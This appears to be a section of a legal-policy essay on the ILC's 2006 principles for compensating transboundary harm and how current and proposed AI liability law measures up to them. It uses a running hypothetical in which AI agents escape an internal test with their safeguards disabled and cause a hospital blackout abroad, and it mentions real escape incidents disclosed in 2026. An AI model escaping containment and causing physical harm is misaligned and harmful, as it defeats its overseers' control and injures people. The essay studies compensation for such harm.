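The UN General Assembly returned to the principles in 2007 and then every three years until 2022, and each time it put off a decision. In November 2022 its Sixth Committee approved, without a vote, a draft resolution that "commends once again" the principles and the 2001 prevention articles to governments, invites them to comment, and asks the Secretary-General for a new collection of court decisions. The Assembly passed it on 7 December as resolution 77/106. Its earlier resolutions on the principles are much the same.

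In 20 years the UN General Assembly has not gone as far as the International Law Commission recommended in 2006. When it asks governments about future action, the only possible convention it mentions is one based on the prevention articles.

The 2022 resolution scheduled the next debate for the 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, so the interval between debates has grown from three years to five. The United Nations' *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the General Assembly* does not list the subject among the items for the committee's 2025 session, and the 2022 resolution remains the latest on it.

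States have continued to discuss the principles at the UN. According to the UN Sixth Committee, 11 delegations spoke in 2016 and 14 in 2019, some of them for groups of countries. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 18th meeting* (2023) reports 17 statements in the 2022 debate, including one for the Alliance of Small Island States. Most speakers were concerned with pollution and climate change, and none mentioned AI.

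Sierra Leone's delegate, Mr. Turay, criticized the delay most sharply. Governments often say that a text from the Commission needs time to mature, or that negotiation might upset its compromises. He replied that each postponement becomes a reason for the next, and that the courts are left to do the Assembly's work. He feared that this would reinforce the committee's image as a "graveyard" for the Commission's work. The argument for waiting is reasonable if courts and governments are using the text in the meantime. They have used the prevention articles to some extent, but the principles much less.

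### What governments want

The table combines the written comments from 2013 with the debates from 2019 and 2022. The UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2020) is the source for the 2019 debate.

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| A treaty covering prevention and compensation | El Salvador, Mexico, Portugal, Sierra Leone, Sudan |
| A treaty based on the prevention articles | Algeria, Egypt |
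| Open to a treaty, or in favour of combining the two texts | Chile, Micronesia, the Netherlands, the Nordic countries |
| Too early for a treaty, or more study first | China, Colombia, Iran, Malaysia |
| Keep the present non-binding form | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Türkiye, the United Kingdom, the United States |

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI models, both oppose a treaty for now. The American delegate applied the Commission's argument about wide acceptance to both texts. The Chinese delegate thought that damage to air, water, soil and living resources differed too much for a single standard, and wanted to see more State practice first.

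Supporters of a treaty mostly want more than the principles offer. In its 2013 comments to the UN Sixth Committee, Portugal hoped for a convention that would establish the liability of the State itself and compensate people for the effects of States' lawful activities. Mexico wanted strict liability for operators in general and unlimited liability for seabed mining, with a mining contractor's holding company required to pay if the contractor could not. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with no money. Mexico also asked for an analysis of cases with more than one State of origin, which would help when a developer rents a data centre abroad.

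Egypt and Sudan found the term "physical consequences" unclear. Sudan was concerned about radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and neither government mentioned software, but the State B hospitals' claim depends on the same term. Malaysia proposed that a State should have to respond to an incident only if it knows about it. This would be fair to a government that a company had deceived, but it would also reward a government for having no reporting law, since it would seldom know about incidents.

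### What governments say they have done

Seven of the UN's 193 members sent comments in the 2013 round, and they reported little about their practice. The Netherlands knew of no instance in which it had relied on either text. Qatar had adopted neither, but suggested that principle 8 should encourage regions with similar environments to make their own conventions. The Philippines described how it carries out the Basel and Stockholm conventions on hazardous waste and persistent chemicals, and cited Republic Act 6969, a 1990 law that predates the principles. Türkiye said in 2022 that it had never invoked either text before an international court or other body.

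Iran reported more concrete steps in 2019. It had developed national liability rules for transporting petroleum and was working on rules for hazardous activities. But the petroleum rules implement treaties that Iran has joined, and its delegate did not attribute the work on hazardous activities to the principles.

Chile went furthest, with its delegate saying in 2022 that States had incorporated both texts into their legislation and invoked them in court because they believed the law required it. If true, this would be strong evidence of customary law. But he named no statute or case, and in the same speech he proposed a working group to examine how States had incorporated the texts, which suggests that the evidence still needed collecting.

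### The count in the courts

For the UN Sixth Committee's 2013 debate, the Secretariat searched the case law of international courts and tribunals. It found five decisions that involved the prevention articles and none that involved the principles. It had also asked governments whether they had relied on either text before an international court. Only the Netherlands and Qatar answered, and neither supplied a case.

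| Decision | Who used the prevention articles | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Tests, International Court of Justice, 1995 | Judge Palmer, dissenting | To support a test for weighing the danger of French nuclear tests |
| MOX Plant, Law of the Sea Tribunal, 2001 | Judge Anderson, separately | To describe a British nuclear fuel plant as a lawful activity |
| OSPAR arbitration, 2003 | Arbitrator Reisman, separately | To support his reading of a treaty on access to information |
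| Pulp Mills, International Court of Justice, 2010 | Argentina and Uruguay | To argue about impact assessment and consultation |
| Advisory opinion, Seabed Disputes Chamber, 2011 | The Chamber | To explain due diligence |

The count of five to none exaggerates the difference, because three of the decisions are older than the principles, and Palmer cited a 1994 draft of what became the prevention articles. Between 2006 and 2013 the count was two to none.

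Of the five cases, only the Seabed Chamber's opinion openly relied on the Commission's text in its own reasoning. In three others, a single judge or arbitrator used the articles in an individual opinion. In Pulp Mills, which concerned a mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, Argentina cited article 13 to show that Uruguay had a duty to consult the people nearby, but the Court found that neither this article nor the other texts Argentina cited created such a duty. Uruguay cited article 9 for its right to go ahead after consultations had failed. It won that point, but the Court based its reasoning on the two countries' own treaty. The Seabed Chamber's opinion also mentioned the Commission's liability work in passing, which the Secretariat did not count.

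None of the five cases was about compensating accident victims. They concerned nuclear tests, two industrial plants, a mining regime and a request for documents, so the lawyers involved would have had little reason to consult the principles. The Secretariat's search covered international bodies, whereas principle 6 sends victims mainly to national courts. The zero count therefore shows that no State had built an international case on the principles by 2013, not that judges had considered them and found them inadequate.

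Later collections added a few cases. Portugal told the committee in 2019 that the newest one contained decisions from the national courts of two countries and an advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. El Salvador later explained that the advisory opinion had referred to the prevention articles, on how serious harm must be before the duty to prevent it applies. Portugal did not specify whether the two national decisions cited the articles or the principles, so one of them may have cited the principles. In 2022 Portugal reported one more case from the previous three years. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, told the same meeting that national and international courts "consistently invoked" both texts, but there are too few reported cases to support that claim, especially for the principles.

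The Commission's articles on State responsibility have been used heavily. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2017) counted 392 references to them in 163 cases between January 2001 and January 2016. Comparing the principles with these articles is a little unfair, because the articles matter in almost any dispute between States, while the principles matter only after a particular kind of accident.

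The principles have at least been put before the International Court of Justice. The file for its climate advisory case includes resolution 61/36 with the principles attached (ICJ, *Transboundary harm from hazardous activities*). Such a file can contain hundreds of documents, and inclusion is not evidence that any judge relied on the principles.

Governments also turn to the prevention articles in diplomacy. In 2019 Bosnia and Herzegovina protested against a Croatian plan to store radioactive waste two miles from the Bosnian town of Novi Grad, whose municipality has more than 30,000 inhabitants. Its delegate argued that the plan conflicted with article 3, on preventing harm. According to the summary record, he did not mention the principles, although they would have let him ask what insurance the operator would hold and whether Croatia would cover the rest. This is understandable, since a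 government that hopes to stop a project will not want to start by discussing compensation for an accident.

### Later treaties, guidelines and laws

Treaty negotiators had the Commission's work on liability before it was finished. In January 2006 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity sent its *Compilation of relevant documents from the work of the International Law Commission* to experts who were discussing liability for damage from genetically modified organisms. The compilation reproduces the State responsibility articles, the prevention articles and the 2004 draft of the loss principles. The secretariat circulated it only "for the information of participants".

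The talks led in 2010 to a supplementary protocol that requires operators to respond to damage and leaves civil liability largely to national law. It does not require States to impose strict liability or compulsory insurance, so even if the draft influenced the negotiators, the protocol falls short of principle 4 on compensation, the draft's main point.

The principles' clearest influence is probably on the UN Environment Programme's 2010 guidelines on national liability laws for activities dangerous to the environment. The guidelines recommend strict liability for the operator, defined as whoever is in command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. That definition closely follows the Commission's in principle 2, which makes it better evidence of the principles' influence than strict liability, which many older treaties contain. The guidelines are voluntary, however, and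 because they deal with environmental damage, a State that followed them closely would still have no rule for a blackout in a foreign hospital.

More recent work has taken up prevention but not compensation. The preamble to the Institut de Droit International's Rabat resolution on harm beyond national jurisdiction (2025) cites the 2001 prevention articles.

### Why so few have used the principles

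The principles' non-binding form cannot fully explain why courts have made so little use of them. The General Assembly took note of the State responsibility articles in 2001 and commended them to governments in almost the same words it used for the principles five years later. Those articles have not become a treaty either, yet courts cite them often.

Courts cite the State responsibility articles because they believe that many of them describe rules that already bind States. The Commission made no such claim for the principles. In the 2013 comments, Colombia denied that the principles reflected customary law, and the United States called both them and the Commission's articles on prevention "innovative and aspirational". The small island States and Chile see more existing law in them. A judge who needs a binding rule will want firmer support, which is easier to find for prevention. Courts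 therefore treat the principles differently from the State responsibility articles more because of doubt that the principles state existing law than because of their form.

The United Kingdom objected in 2019 to a "one-size-fits-all" approach, preferring initiatives designed for particular activities. Generality is a drawback for anyone drafting a treaty, because the principles do not say how much insurance an operator should hold or how large a fund should be. But it explains the principles' limited use in treaties better than their limited use in courts, because courts have cited the prevention articles, which are just as general and cover the same activities.

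The British delegate also pointed out that binding agreements for particular sectors and regions already cover these topics. That is true of tanker spills and nuclear accidents. Someone harmed by a tanker spill can claim directly from the shipowner's insurer and the oil funds, and does not need a general recommendation. The argument is weaker for other industries and does not apply to AI. Governments signed the Lugano Convention in 1993 and the Kiev Protocol on industrial accidents in 2003, but too few ratified them for either to enter into force.

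Lugano and Kiev also help to test the other explanations. Both are binding, and the Kiev Protocol is specific as well, yet governments have not brought either into force. Their reluctance seems to be partly about liability itself.

States may also fear becoming debtors, though governments rarely say so in public. In the 2019 and 2022 debates, opponents of a treaty cited flexibility, existing agreements and the variety of environmental damage, and none objected to the cost. But some supporters' statements gave them reason to worry about it. Sudan spoke of States sharing the costs of transboundary harm. The small island States argued that they produce less than 1% of fossil fuel emissions and that making them pay for damage caused by others is unjust. A large industrial country could take these statements as a sign that it would be expected to pay under a treaty. The principles themselves let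 a State pass all the costs on to its industry, so fear of debt is a better explanation for resisting a treaty than for ignoring the present text.

There may also have been few occasions to use the principles. Accidents that meet their conditions and fall outside the existing treaties are uncommon, and the companies responsible often settle, as Sandoz did. This convincingly explains why courts have said so little about the principles, but it does not excuse governments that have passed no laws, because a liability scheme has to exist before the accident.

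### Influence without citation

Defenders of the principles can answer that citation counts understate their influence, which is likely to be indirect because the principles are residual. New Zealand's delegate said that both texts had informed national and international best practice. El Salvador thought in 2019 that the principles could shape what States do and so give rise to binding custom. An official who borrows a definition from the principles for a bill has no reason to name the source, and a UN search would not find the borrowing.

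This is plausible but very hard to check, because most of what the principles recommend was already in treaties and national laws when the Commission wrote them. Iran's delegate remarked that the texts contain elements common to civil liability rules in many countries. A State with strict liability and compulsory insurance may therefore match principle 4 even if nobody in its government has read it. Better evidence of influence would be a bill's drafting papers, or wording that first appeared in the principles, such as the Commission's definition of an operator.

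The distinction hardly matters to an injured person, since a good liability law provides the same compensation whatever inspired it. It matters more to a government deciding whether to use the principles for AI, which would find no record of how courts have interpreted them. A developer's lawyers could therefore dispute every phrase.

The Assembly's invitation to comment is still open, so before 2027 a state could ask for the clarification of "physical consequences" that Egypt and Sudan wanted, and add an example in which software shuts down a power grid.

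## How current and proposed AI liability law compares with the principles

A country can follow the 2006 principles without mentioning them, so the comparison depends on what its law contains. The principles' main recommendations on compensation can be grouped into six: liability without proof of fault, compulsory financial security, an industry fund, further money through the State, equal treatment of foreign victims, and access to evidence.

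The table applies them to the EU's revised law on defective products, to ordinary American and English law, and to a model bill for American states.

| Item | EU product law | US tort law | English law | Model US product bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Yes, if the product was defective | Only for some product defects and a few dangerous activities | Rarely, mainly for physical products | Partly, because a court must find a defect |
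| Compulsory security | No | No | No | No |
| Industry fund | Optional | No | No | No |
| Further money through the State | Optional, preferably not from public revenue | No | No | No |
| Foreign victims | Same rights, but only for individuals | May sue, but a court may decline the case | May sue, but a court may decline the case | Covered if the developer does business in the state |
| Evidence | Disclosure, and presumptions in the victim's favour | Broad pre-trial discovery | Ordinary court disclosure | Six years of records |

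All four have something to offer on liability and evidence, but none of them makes sure that a developer or anyone else can pay.

### The EU's revised product law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, even when customers use it only through the cloud, and counts AI developers as manufacturers. It covers products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed from 9 December. A model released in the EU in November 2026 would stay under the 1985 law unless its developer later modified it substantially, which would make it a new product.

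A victim must prove that the product was defective, which principle 4 does not require. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour. An AI agent that disabled a hospital would almost certainly count as defective.

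The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. After the incidents developers disclosed in 2026, a company could hardly use this defence for agents escaping from a test, but it might work for a kind of failure nobody had seen before. The directive lets a government remove the defence for particular kinds of product on grounds such as public security, and frontier models would be an obvious candidate.

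The directive does best on evidence. If a claimant with a plausible case requests it, the court can order the company to disclose evidence and to present technical material in an understandable form. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claim about an AI system, where the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The company may rebut these presumptions, and the court can restrict who sees its trade secrets. Principle 6 calls only for "appropriate" access to information, so EU law goes further than the Commission did on this point.

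The directive does much less for hospitals and governments, because only individuals can claim. Suppose the company in State A had been selling its agents in the EU, State B was a member, and $2 billion of the $3 billion in physical harm consisted of deaths, injuries and damage to people's own belongings. The directive would cover that $2 billion, but not the other $1 billion, for equipment and stock belonging to hospitals and businesses, or the $1 billion spent on the emergency response. It would also not cover the lost business, because it does not compensate pure economic loss. The directive is more generous than the principles in one respect, since it compensates people when a defective product destroys their personal files.

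The directive might not cover the original accident at all, because the agents escaped from an internal test. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never supplied the product in the EU or put it into commercial use there, and a company testing an unreleased model on servers outside the EU could probably prove this. If the company was already selling an ordinary version of the model in Europe, patients could argue that the two were the same product, but the company would reply that a copy with its safeguards off was a different one. The directive therefore fits accidents with models on the market much better than accidents in the laboratory, where the case for treating frontier AI as a hazardous activity is strongest.

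Free open-source software is outside the directive unless someone develops or supplies it commercially. Supplying a product without charge can still be commercial, so a company that published a model's weights to win customers might be liable, while a university that published weights probably would not be. Whoever builds the free model into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

The directive forbids member States to cap a manufacturer's liability, whereas the principles allow caps. But the directive does not require insurance. If the manufacturer is insolvent, member States "may" compensate victims through a fund, "preferably not funded by public revenue". Under paragraph 5 of principle 4, by contrast, the State of origin should make sure that additional money is available. The EU has left the question of whether manufacturers can obtain insurance to a European Commission evaluation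 due by December 2030.

A companion law would have helped some of the people the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses could have used it as well as individuals, so it might have helped a hospital with wrecked equipment. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the hospital would now have to rely on the ordinary law of whichever country's rules applied. Tran treats both directives as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for people injured by AI to obtain evidence.

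### Negligence in the United States and England

American law is strong on the checklist's evidence requirement but weak on nearly all the others. Liability is mostly a matter of state law. A victim usually has to prove negligence or show that a product was defective. In many states, a claim of defective design depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, so the manufacturer's care matters even in a product liability claim. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. The developer's containment audit in the State B case could therefore defeat a claim in the United States, even if the hospitals had used discovery to read every log.

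On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a statement on liability under English law for harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The taskforce's statements do not bind judges, but courts have widely cited its earlier ones on digital assets, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing law can generally deal with such harm and that England does not need a special regime. Contracts allocate most losses between businesses in an AI supply chain, and negligence covers most other cases.

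The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This view would help State B on causation, since the taskforce was answering the argument that the AI's own decision breaks the link between the company and the harm. In a negligence claim, the hospitals would still have to show that the company had been careless.

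A developer is less likely to be liable if a criminal misuses its model. The taskforce compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable for a stabbing. But the developer may be liable if the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer should have prevented the misuse and could have done so. The more general the model's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable. The law firm A&O Shearman was surprised that developers might be liable for creating a "source of danger", an idea that at least resembles the Commission's concern with risk.

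Liability without fault would apply mainly where AI is part of a physical product. Otherwise, in the taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The International Law Commission wrote the 2006 principles to prevent that outcome. English law may move closer to the principles, because the Law Commission, the official body that reviews it, is considering how product liability should treat AI and other software.

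China's general law is closer to the principles. Under its Civil Code, in force since 2021, producers are liable for harm from defective products, and anyone who carries on a highly dangerous operation is liable for the harm it causes, both without proof of fault. The code's specific provisions on such operations cover nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives and similar physical dangers. Patients injured by AI agents would have to persuade a court that the general rule on dangerous operations extends to software, much as they would have to persuade an American court to add AI to the activities, such as blasting, that carry strict liability. Neither Chinese rule requires AI developers to hold insurance.

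### A product bill for American states

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template bill that any state legislature could adopt. Unlike the institute's bill on catastrophes, which would make frontier developers strictly liable, it uses ordinary product law and covers harm of any size. It would declare a frontier model to be a product and its developer the manufacturer. Its definition of a frontier model covers general-purpose models that could kill or injure people, or seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, if they operated without meaningful human control.

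Victims would still have to show a defect. The bill lists factors for the court to consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model, how well the developer protected it against theft and misuse, and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release. Meeting an industry standard would not by itself defeat a claim, so the audit in the State B case would not settle the matter. But many of the factors concern whether the developer's precautions were reasonable. The bill therefore falls between negligence, under which the audit might end the claim, and principle 4, under which the audit has no effect on liability.

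Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate (legally sufficient) cause of the harm would each be liable for the whole loss. Suppose a power company connects a defective model to its switches and a family loses $10 million in the resulting accident. If a court puts 70% of the responsibility on the power company and 30% on the developer, the family can collect the full $10 million from the developer, which may then claim $7 million from the power company. If the power company is bankrupt, the developer bears the whole loss. This gives victims some of the protection that compulsory insurance would, but only if at least one liable company can pay.

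The bill would bar developers from using contracts to pass their liability to customers. They would have to keep logs and test results for at least six years after deploying or releasing a model, and a court could draw conclusions against them if relevant records were missing. The bill would apply to any developer that regularly does business in the state, wherever the injury happens. A patient in Kenya could in principle rely on it against a developer with customers in New York. The developer would probably challenge that reach, and a judge could still decide that Kenyan courts should hear the case.

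The bill contains no insurance requirement, fund or public guarantee. A state that passed it would improve a victim's chance of winning a lawsuit but do little to ensure that the victim was paid.

### Amodei's proposals to Congress

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, limits to stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and controls on the overall pace of frontier development (Amodei, 2026).

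All five aim to prevent accidents, and none deals with liability, insurance or compensation. They resemble the 2001 prevention articles, which also rely on assessment and official control before an accident happens. A country that enacted them would find it easier to show that it had exercised due diligence.

They would help victims indirectly. A risk assessment is evidence of what a developer knew, and an evaluator inside the company would be an independent witness. Under a rule like the EU's, courts would also presume that a product was defective if its developer broke a mandatory safety requirement. But Amodei accepts that the risks can never fall to zero, and a company could comply with all five elements and still lose control of its agents. Under a negligence rule, its compliance would be a good defence against the hospitals.

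Congress may not adopt the proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that they had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

### What other compensation schemes offer

Tran starts with how to compensate people, a question Amodei's outline leaves aside. One model is the compensation schemes for Covid-19 vaccine injuries run by the World Health Organization, UNICEF and Covax, the programme that shared vaccines internationally. These schemes paid people without requiring proof of fault, and covered those in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. Manufacturers also benefited, because they could deliver vaccines quickly without studying every country's liability law.

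Nuclear power is the other main model. The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy about $50 million to $65 million of private insurance and backed it with a federal guarantee. The Paris Convention system now provides at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million at the national level and €300 million from the participating States together. The total of €1.5 billion is far more than the oil funds offer for one spill but much less than the $4 billion of clearly covered losses in State B.

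Tran takes four elements from these schemes: strict liability, channelling, pooled compensation funds and international sharing of risk. The first three correspond to parts of principle 4 and the last to principle 7, so Tran reaches something close to the Commission's scheme by a different route. Tran does not recommend copying it, and gives several reasons for doubt.

Channelling liability to the operator works for reactors because their operators are large companies, whereas the firm that deploys an AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. This is a good reason not to channel all AI liability to deployers, but a much weaker reason not to channel liability for a few severe accidents to frontier developers. When governments negotiated the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria also objected that placing all liability on the operator lets others escape the consequences of their own negligence.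 A law can partly meet that objection by letting the operator recover from a careless contractor after it has paid the victims.

A fund also needs a definition of the accidents it covers. Vaccine schemes could identify the product and the injured person, but governments might argue for years over what counts as an AI incident. A fund limited to physical harm above a certain size would be easier to run, though it would leave out the gradual harms that Tran also discusses, such as bias and damage to public knowledge.

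Setting the amounts is also difficult. High uniform minimums like those in Europe could exclude countries with little capital or few insurers. The Vienna Convention on nuclear damage lets each State set its own level, so the protection it offers varies.

### What a State could enact alone

State A could meet all six items without waiting for any other country. It would need a law making the operator of certain listed activities, such as testing agents with their safeguards off, liable without proof of fault. The law should treat the shutdown of essential services through software as a physical consequence. It should also make the developer liable when someone else's copy of a published model causes a foreseeable disaster.

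The European Union's product liability directive forbids stricter national rules on liability for defective products. It leaves other grounds of liability alone and gives the example of operators' strict liability for genetically modified organisms. A member State could therefore draft a law that bases liability on the dangerous activity, as the International Law Commission did, rather than on a defect in a product.

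Financial security is simple to require by law, even if it is hard to buy. State A could make proof of insurance or another guarantee a condition of permission to run the listed tests. It could finance the industry fund with a levy and charge for a public guarantee behind the fund. On evidence, it could combine the EU's presumptions with the American model bill's record-keeping rule, and start the six-year period at the test itself so that the rule clearly covered laboratory accidents. To provide equal treatment, it could give people injured abroad the same claims as residents and stop its courts from sending those claims elsewhere.

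The usual objection, that developers would move to a country with cheaper rules, is not very convincing for insurance. On the higher of the two earlier estimates, $1 billion of cover has an expected cost of $10 million a year, or 0.025% of revenue for a developer that takes in $40 billion. Few companies would move their researchers abroad even if insurers charged ten times as much, or 0.25% of revenue. Developers would have a stronger reason to move if they faced uncapped liability for a disaster costing hundreds of billions, or a rule that stopped work whenever insurers had no cover to sell.

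State A's voters may be a bigger obstacle than its companies, because much of the money would go to people in other countries. A government is likely to adopt evidence rules first, since they cost the treasury little and also help domestic victims, and would probably adopt a guarantee for foreign hospitals last.

Even if State B has no AI developers of its own, it could require any company that sells AI services there to hold financial security in the country and appoint a local representative whom victims can sue. The EU's directive already lets people claim from a foreign manufacturer's importer or authorised representative. This approach works only with companies that want customers in State B, so it gives no protection against a developer that does no business there but whose agents end up there by accident.

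### What would need a treaty

Principle 7, paragraph 1, encourages States to make global, regional or bilateral agreements on particular kinds of hazardous activity where these would provide effective arrangements. For AI, the case for an agreement is strongest on matters that one country cannot settle alone. These include enforcing State B's judgments in State A, deciding which country is the State of origin when the work is spread over several, dividing a company's money among victims in many places, and setting up an international fund.

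A treaty would also let governments adopt the expensive measures together. But the countries with the most to agree about are competitors. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that Chinese companies already build models near the frontier. If the United States paused AI development and China did not, the danger might come from Chinese models instead, which would also overtake American ones. This argument applies less strongly to compensation than to pauses, because a developer that pays for insurance can keep working.

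Secrecy is probably the harder problem. To pay claims from a common fund, governments would need to know how an accident happened, and that information might reveal what a country's best model can do. Tran expects unequal transparency and strategic mistrust between the United States and China to make such negotiations difficult, and thinks governments focused on security and economic dominance may prefer to let other countries bear the risk. Governments may also want to exclude their military and intelligence uses of AI from any scheme, which would leave out some of the most dangerous work.

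Rival blocs might instead make separate treaties. The Paris and Vienna systems for nuclear liability ran independently until a 1988 protocol connected them, two years after the Chernobyl disaster. Before then, an accident in a Paris country did not automatically make anyone liable for damage in a Vienna country. Separate American and Chinese schemes for AI could leave the same gap, with victims on each side having no claim on the other's fund.

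Smaller agreements are more realistic. A group of countries that buy AI services but do not build leading models could set the same security requirement for access to their markets. Developers would find this harder to refuse than a demand from a single country. The countries could also recognise one another's judgments and share the cost of a claims body. Their agreement would not bind the main States of origin, so it would have no effect on a developer with no assets or customers in the group.

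The United States and China may find it easier to agree on warnings than on compensation. Amodei welcomed steps the White House had taken to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would carry out part of principle 5 without requiring either government to accept that its companies owe anyone compensation.
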